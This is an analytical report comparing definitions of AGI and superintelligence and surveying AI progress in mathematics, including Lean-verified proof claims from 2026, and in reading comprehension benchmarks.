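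Even written criteria can vary between copies. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes the 90% average on the exam questions but omits the 75% minimum for each subject. A system that scored 92% in 56 of the 57 subjects in Hendrycks's set and 60% in the last would average about 91%, so it would pass under this copy but fail under the version with the minimum.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* treats AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that a commercially available system meets two conditions. The system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and running it must cost at most five times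 as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is the most carefully written. It compares the AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the target stays fixed. The allowance of 10% of tasks prevents one unusual duty from ruling out a whole occupation, although falling short in a single occupation could still keep an AI from qualifying as AGI. The definition also allows a higher price than HLMI does. If a professional costs $50 an hour, an AI that does better work at $200 an hour qualifies as AGI under the panel's definition but not as HLMI.

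However, a footnote to the same publication describes the event differently, as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher threshold than the 90th percentile, which about 1,000 people exceed in an occupation with 10,000 members. Forecasters who had the footnote in mind would reasonably have given later dates.

A vote of experts is also risky, because the experts may still disagree after the event. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that such a system already exists, while 3.9% said that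 nobody could ever build one. The sample is small, but if AI researchers can't agree on whether AGI already exists under this definition, the definition isn't tied to something they can all observe.

### Levels and scores

Instead of one event, some definitions provide a ladder. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. Leaving aside level 0, which is software without AI, its levels depend on how many people a system matches or beats, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

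- Level 1, Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

The ladder applies separately to narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the table that lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as superhuman narrow systems, while a general system at level 5 would be superintelligence. To move from level 4 to level 5, a system must outperform only the remaining 1% of people, but they include every world champion and leading scientist. A level 5 system can be ahead of everyone by any margin, so level 5 is a lower threshold than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

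Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This is an improvement, since most current language models are clearly neither narrow nor fully general. But forecasters would then have to choose a point on another scale.

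*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives AI systems a single overall score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists developed from human test results. The score has ten components, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

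Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the components equally. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory gets 9 points from the two, but it is odd to call a system that cannot retain new information partly generally intelligent. The objection has force against intermediate scores, because a system at 90% overall could be slightly weak at everything or have no long-term memory at all. It has less force against the threshold itself, because a system needs full marks on every component to reach 100%.

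*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten components have an advantage for forecasting because psychologists fixed them before anyone tested these systems, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities on which a favourite model does badly. The same paper finds the definition unclear on whether performing when prompted is enough. A score of 100% means parity with an educated adult, and the scale doesn't measure how far a system has gone beyond that.

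### The highest definitions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses a far more demanding definition of AGI. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts, and can also learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. Aguirre points out that no human can do this, and that it is closer to what a large group of top experts could do together. He has separate terms for systems at average human level and at typical expert level, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass humanity's collective expertise.

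He also doubts that there is any such thing as "human level". People differ enormously in ability at any kind of work, and an AI could be far ahead in some abilities and behind in others. He uses thresholds anyway, because he thinks certain levels correspond to large changes in AI's effect on society.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The copy consulted here gives the organisers' count of signatures as 71,390.

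The Future of Life Institute's own press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the phrase "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This omits the statement's word "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". A system that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent under the press release's wording but not under the statement's.

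This would usually be a quibble, but the signatories want a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Two American legislators, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, said in September 2026 that they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, so legislators cannot wait to see whether a system outperforms everyone. They would need some earlier sign that a regulator could check.

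| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | On what | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, on quality and cost | Every task | Nobody |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers, on quality and cost | Every occupation | Nobody |
| Weakly general AI | Roughly a college-educated person | Four tests | Demonstration, developers or a vote of three |
| First general AI system | At least some humans | Four harder tests, one of them physical | Demonstration, developers or a vote of three |
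| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025, at up to five times the cost | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Majority of an expert panel |
| *Levels of AGI*, level 5 | Everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | No fixed rule |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive components | A score of 100% |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No fixed rule |
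| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Everyone, significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No fixed rule |

These thresholds differ greatly depending on whether they include physical work. An AI that could outthink everyone alive but had clumsy robots would count as superintelligence under the statement, but it would not be HLMI or even Metaculus's first general AI system. So a late date for either of those events does not necessarily imply a late date for superhuman thinking.

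### Thresholds that developers set

AI companies' safety policies mostly begin with a possible harm and work back to the ability that would make it likely. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). Under these policies, a model that crosses a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards.

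A model doesn't have to be better than experts to cross some of these thresholds. If it gives a beginner the help that a competent specialist could give, the danger is that many more people have access to that help. Conversely, a model could write better poetry than any human ever has without coming near any of these thresholds.

Anthropic also has a threshold for research speed, which a model crosses if it doubles the pace of AI progress and sustains that pace. This threshold is more relevant to Good's argument, but it is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions difficulties such as having to manage ambiguous goals and the long time it can take to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

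The report also describes a pilot study with a similar threshold, six years of progress (2018 to 2024) compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. These forecasts are for a tripling of the pace, so they don't apply directly to Anthropic's lower threshold of a doubling.

Other thresholds depend entirely on an AI's effects. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, lists several. The writer Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" as AI with at least as large an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and uses "PASTA" for AI that automates scientific and technological progress. An AI could meet either definition without being generally intelligent. These definitions describe events that obviously matter, but such events are easiest to identify once they are well under way, when a warning is less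 useful.

### Whether "superhuman" marks a real threshold

One reason to treat superhuman ability as a threshold is that once a system is better than all the experts, they may be unable to distinguish a brilliant answer from a subtly wrong one. While it is worse than they are, they can find its mistakes. This is a serious concern, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. If a machine finds the two prime factors of a number too large for any person to factor, anyone with a calculator program can multiply them to check. By contrast, experts may struggle to check even a mediocre thirty-year economic plan. So people lose the ability to check at different points in different fields, sometimes well before the machine is better than the experts.

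Scales that compare AI with humans also stop measuring ability above a certain level. *Levels of AGI* ends at "better than everyone", and Hendrycks's score ends at 100%. On the scale of Romero and colleagues, with base 10, a question that only one of the world's eight billion people could answer would be at about level 9.9, and the formula would give infinity for a question that nobody could answer. This break is real, but it is in the scale used to measure ability. Chess players have the same problem with programs that always beat them, and they deal with it by rating the programs against one another.

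The third reason is that AI may speed up AI research. In the pilot study above, forecasters' estimates for the tripling of progress rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. (These were presumably the superforecasters, since the experts had already said 20%.) They evidently thought this threshold would matter but not settle the question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided over how likely such a feedback loop is. The loop depends on skill at AI research, which a system could have while being very bad at other tasks, such as comforting a child or fixing a boiler.

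The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of ability will produce sudden effects, because businesses and institutions take years to put a technology to use. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not help managers or governments decide what to do next.

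There is some evidence that ability grows smoothly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did tasks from their kind of job. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of "crashing waves", abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If recent trends persist, they expect that by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. That standard is far below superhuman, so the results don't rule out a jump at higher levels of ability, but they do mean that anyone who expects one should have to give evidence for it.

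Smooth growth in ability can have sudden effects. A job with 1,000 steps might fail if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one such job in 23,000. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.99% about 90%. The success rate per step has risen by less than one percentage point, but the system has gone from almost always failing to usually finishing the job. Real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt.

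The point about adoption applies most strongly to employment, because a hospital or law firm will not reorganise as soon as a model passes a test. It applies much less to the harms covered by the developers' policies, because an attacker needs only one working copy. It applies even less to AI research, because the developer is the first user and can start before outsiders know the model exists.

Even an arbitrary threshold can be useful. The risk of a crash doesn't jump suddenly at the legal blood alcohol limit, but the limit works because police can measure a driver's blood alcohol and drivers know the penalty for exceeding it. "Superhuman AI" has no comparable test, and the three reasons for caring about it point to different abilities that could arrive years apart. Forecasters would do better to ask about each ability separately and forecast a date for each.

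## Mathematics: solving set problems, proving new results and choosing what to prove

Being good at mathematics takes at least four abilities, and a person or a machine can have some of them without the others:

1. Solving contest problems, which somebody designed to have a short, clever solution.
2. Solving hard problems with known answers, where a specialist has already done the work.
3. Settling open problems, where nobody knows the answer.
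4. Building theory and choosing what to prove, which means deciding which definitions, questions and conjectures deserve years of effort.

The human standard rises with each item on the list. In contests, AI is compared with talented students; on the second kind of problem, with specialists; on an open problem, with everyone who has ever tried to solve it; and in theory-building, with a handful of people per century. Between 2024 and late 2026, AI made great progress on the first three.

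### Contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school-age students from each country six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Google DeepMind achieved a silver-medal performance at the 2024 Olympiad, according to a timeline from the non-profit Lean FRO. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, enough for gold. In 2026, AI companies claimed full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

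If the companies' claims are right, their systems beat about 99% of a highly selected group of students and could only tie with the other seven. The students had nine hours and no help, so a fair comparison would have to account for how many attempts each system made and how much computing it used.

According to the same timeline, a system called AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, during the competition, so it could not have found the official solutions online.

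Contest results provide fairly little evidence about research ability. Unlike researchers, contestants know that each problem has a solution, can be solved in an afternoon and needs no advanced theory.

### Hard problems with known answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark to be much harder than any contest. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a rise few forecasters had predicted. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they probably do not explain most of the rise of more than 90 percentage points.

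The natural comparison is with a specialist in each problem's field. Nobody specializes in all of these fields, so a system that solves nearly the whole set has more breadth than any single mathematician. But it cannot beat the people who wrote the problems, since they already have the answers. A correct final answer can also come from a lucky guess or a faulty argument. In research, the argument has to be right, and someone has to check it.

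### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument step by step. The most important results below rely on one called Lean, which is also a programming language. A person or an AI writes the statement of a theorem in Lean and then a proof.

In Lean, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that kind. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even can be applied to the number 12 and a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, and it returns a proof that 12 is even. If it is applied to 10 and a proof that 10 is divisible by 5, Lean rejects the input because the function accepts only proofs of divisibility by 4.

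A long proof contains millions of such pieces. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that they all fit together, starting from a few basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The check is the same whether the proof came from a Fields medallist or from an AI after a thousand failed attempts.

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. De Moura, who created Lean, published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026, and Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of these, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked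 the proof. This is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past several kernels that are unlikely to all have the same bug.

Lean can also be used to rewrite accepted proofs. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean version of the proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. It contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, by Anthropic's count.

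Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to do the same job and has led a community effort on it since 2024. He compiled Anthropic's code himself and says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is fair, since nobody doubted the theorem. The result is still good evidence of how fast AI can now do work that experts had expected to take years.

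### What the check leaves out

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

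That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. Making the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the file stated the theorem only for cases where a equals b. Any counterexample would then satisfy 2aⁿ = cⁿ, so c/a would be the nth root of 2, which is irrational. A good student could prove this version in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

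An expert can easily read a two-line statement, but a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous geometry problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics that human experts have checked. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Presumably an error in the definitions would most likely have made the theorem false.

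### Open problems

Solving an open problem means doing something nobody has done before, but how impressive that is depends on who has tried. The best mathematicians of several generations have worked on some problems, while others may have stayed open because only a few people looked at them and lost interest.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of problems of both sorts. FrontierMath Erdős, another benchmark from Epoch AI, contains 68 open problems. AI solved two of them (3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. These rates are far below 97.6%, which gives some indication of how much harder a problem is when nobody has the answer. AI can also help in a smaller role. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case in which the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

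Results in autumn 2026 changed many mathematicians' minds. Several concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before September 2026, only one had been solved.

**Navier–Stokes.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it can, and published a written proof by an unreleased model along with a proof in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the model ran as a group of 10,000 agents. Quanta judged that the result, if it holds up, is by far the most important AI proof to date.

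A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but people who read the paper to learn why may be following an argument that no computer has checked.

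On 6 October, OpenAI published further results, totalling 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By 12 November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, but as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

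Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem requires two proofs, one that the theory is mathematically sound and one that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). On 26 October OpenAI claimed the first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to understand fully.

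**The Riemann Hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that these zeros, apart from some "trivial" ones, all lie on a single line. If he was right, the count of primes strays as little as possible from the standard estimate, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean that he had found with Claude.

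The next day, the developers and users of Lean certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the Mathlib statement.
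4. Several kernels, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In the first and third checks, published on 21 November, the communities checked the statement. Four days later, Hindustan Times wrote in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing so. The article quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, as 98% or 99% certain that the proof is correct.

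The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, but this is not evidence against the proof. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The position in late November 2026 was as follows.

| Claim | Who made it | State of the checking | Source |
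|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth fluid flow can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof probably right, but differs from the paper | Hindustan Times |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | Three retracted, many not yet fully checked | Xena |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Output released for experts to study | Hindustan Times |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Output released for experts to study | Hindustan Times |
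| Yang–Mills theory is sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists satisfied, written proof unpublished | Mint |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Certified, including the statement | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| A fluid flow can break down with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | No outside check yet, and part of the evidence unreleased | Hindustan Times |

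### Why superhuman ability is easiest to establish here

The Riemann Hypothesis was open for 167 years, but volunteers checked the proof in about a day. They only had to read one statement and run some programs, and hardly any of them could have found the proof themselves. Few other fields have a comparable way for people to check work they could not have produced.

Open problems also avoid most of the difficulties with human baselines. The AI is compared with all mathematicians, who have been able to work on the problem since it was posed, and annotators' mistakes cannot distort the marking.

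The answer to an open problem should not be in a model's training text either, but this is not certain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year before OpenAI's announcement. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account, in which he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the model had help from unpublished human work, though this isn't evidence that it copied anything.

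### Whether AI is already superhuman at proving things

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". This is unlikely to be promotion for AI companies, since most of the post warns that hasty, AI-driven formalisation could do lasting damage. Sceptics can accept this assessment and still object that the successes are selected examples, that they cost too much, or that people did the difficult part.

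OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, or about one family for every 11 problems. This ratio only roughly indicates the success rate, because a family can contain several results. One verified proof is enough to show that AI can settle a problem no human has settled, but the failures count heavily against the claim that it can do so reliably. Human mathematicians also fail at most open problems they try, and nobody has given the same 4,000 problems to a group of experts with a deadline.

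We can do this calculation only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group on mathematics and AI had urged companies to publish details such as prompts and computing costs, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. Outsiders have much less information about most of the famous single results.

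The objection about cost is weaker. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, and each family counts as one result, the true figure is about 32 hours per result. That is still far less than the months a mathematician might spend on a paper. Navier–Stokes took much more computing. The agents worked for about 88 hours, which is about 100 years of continuous work if all 10,000 of them ran throughout. A company can pay for that much computing to solve an important problem, but not to answer every question a graduate student might ask.

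How much people contribute varies from case to case. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his own note, in which he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he has not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Because a mathematician and an AI produced the proof together, it does not show that the AI would have found it alone.

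OpenAI's agents seem to have worked more independently on Navier–Stokes, but they too had a kind of hint, because the company started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Someone who knows that a problem is solvable doesn't have to worry, as earlier researchers did, that the effort is hopeless.

At proving statements that people have already written down, the best AI systems have more breadth than any individual mathematician and are usually faster. On a few famous problems, they have gone further than the entire profession had without them. This makes them superhuman at proving in the sense that matters most for research, which is getting results that people could not. But they are not ahead on every problem, and they fail to solve most of the open problems they try.

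### Choosing what to prove

Riemann's greatest contribution to this subject was arguably the link between primes and the zeros of the zeta function, which gave mathematicians a question they have worked on for 167 years. None of the AI results above introduced a question like that. The Clay Mathematics Institute picked the Millennium problems, and OpenAI posed the 4,000 in its collection.

The Yang–Mills proof is a good example of the division of labour, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that if there had been "ten Balabans" the work would have been finished by the 1990s. On this view, the AI supplied a huge amount of skilled labour to a programme that one person had already laid out. Witten sees no similar starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that a proof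 is "pretty far off". If an AI produces one soon, that will be much better evidence of theory-building than anything so far.

Many mathematicians also wanted to learn ideas from the proofs. Nearly everyone already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, and Maynard said that people really wanted to know why it is true. That is hard to learn from seventeen million lines of Lean. Alpöge says that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he also thinks that having a proof and understanding it have become two different things.

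It is too early to rule out new theory in the AI proofs. Those 17 million lines could contain a powerful idea that nobody has noticed. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation of the Riemann proof's methods, and AI may turn out to be good at writing such explanations too.

Progress on this fourth ability is hard to measure because it can take decades to learn whether a question was a good one. A partial test would have AI systems and leading mathematicians propose conjectures in the same field, hide who proposed which, and let other mathematicians choose which ones to work on. After five or ten years, the organisers could count how many led to new methods or to results in other fields. A system that did better than the mathematicians would be superhuman at proposing useful conjectures, a skill that Lean cannot check.

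## Reading: volume, comprehension and synthesis

No program can check that someone has understood a book the way Lean can check a proof, so claims about machine reading depend on tests that people write and mark. Russell's first two premises were that machines will read with understanding and that, very soon afterwards, they will have read everything. These premises involve separate abilities, which are getting through a huge amount of text, understanding a single passage, using a very long document, and drawing conclusions from a whole literature. AI is far ahead of everyone at the first, and the case for calling it superhuman gets weaker with each ability after that.

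### The amount of text

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day reads 120,000 words a day, or about 44 million a year. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gives both counts for seven literary works, which average 85,526 tokens and 69,456 words, which works out to about 0.81 words per token.

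Most leading developers no longer publish how much text they train on, but Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Text | Words | Time for this reader |
|---|---|---|
| One literary work of average length | 69,000 | Just under 5 hours |
| A million tokens, about the most that Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 can take in at once | 810,000 | About a week |
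| A reading career of 50 years | 2.2 billion | 50 years |
| Llama 3's training text | 12 trillion | About 280,000 years |

The last row is a rough estimate because the training text includes computer code and many languages, which have different conversion rates. Even if the true figure were half as large, the reader would need 140,000 years.

Llama 3's training text is about as long as 175 million books of that average length, more than the 150 million in Russell's estimate. But most of that text comes from web pages, and many of the world's books exist only on library shelves or are under copyright, so the training text doesn't include all of them.

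After training, a model can recite some famous texts, but it retains very little of most of the other texts it was trained on.

### The machines that "read better than people" in 2018

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the original version, every answer is a string of words that the system has to pick out of the paragraph. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored a fraction of a point above the benchmark's human score of 82.3%, and news outlets reported that computers could now read better than people.

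The human score of 82% on SQuAD is oddly low for a test in which the answer is on the page. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* explains that at least three crowd workers answered each question, and the designers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the truth. If that worker marked "in 1815" and the others marked "1815", the exact-match score counted the human attempt as wrong. The designers paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers could learn where workers usually began and ended a phrase, so part of its lead probably came from imitating their habits.

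The next benchmarks had similar problems. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder set of language tasks, on which its baseline systems trailed humans by nearly 20 points. By 2023 the human entry ranked eighth on the leaderboard. For one task, people had answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test that the systems took. Some of the official answers are also wrong, so careful readers lose points. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In another item, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" incorrect.

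Some systems also scored well without reading the material. Researchers found that a program could often tell whether a sentence contradicted another that it had not seen, because crowd workers tended to use words like "not" when writing contradictions. Another system answered 76% of factual questions correctly when the questions and answers overlapped with its training data, but under 2% when neither did.

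At least one flaw favoured humans. Several human scores on SuperGLUE came from a majority vote of five workers, which is usually more accurate than one worker's answer. But one task paid $3.60 an hour, which gave workers little reason to read carefully.

Today's models are much better than those of 2018, and GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks's scale. The best models can probably now answer questions about a short passage at least as well as most educated adults. The old benchmarks did not establish this, and newer tests seldom carefully compare models with humans.

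### Long documents

The usual test of reading long texts hides one sentence (the "needle") in a large amount of other text (the "haystack") and asks a question about that sentence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find. If the question repeats words from the needle, a word processor's search function could find it.

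*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that shortcut. In one item, the hidden sentence mentions that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. GPT-4o, one of the better models at the time, scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, about a third of a novel.

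Language models find relevant text through attention. The model computes a list of numbers from the question and another from each part of the document, and the parts whose lists best match the question's have the most influence on the answer. Shared words help create a match. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the difficulty of finding a relevant passage in a long text when it shares no words with the question.

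Newer models do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to a million characters, roughly three novels, and required models to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one version, a second hidden sentence supplied the background fact the reader would otherwise have to know. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 each cited both kinds of sentence at least 95% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 65% of the time and the second 21% of the time.

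The researchers then made the second sentence contradict general knowledge. Most models got worse, some sharply. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still usually gave the answer the text supported, but they cited the right lines less often. This is a particular danger for a system that has read a great deal, because it may answer from what such texts usually say instead of from the text in front of it.

In a test on real news articles, models often answered correctly without fully citing their evidence. Banerjee and colleagues gave models 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles, and supplied those articles along with 20 irrelevant ones. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. But the share of answers that were both correct and fully cited was 50 to 74 percentage points lower, depending on the model. A model may have used a fact without citing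 it, so the missing citations don't show whether it combined the articles or guessed from one of them.

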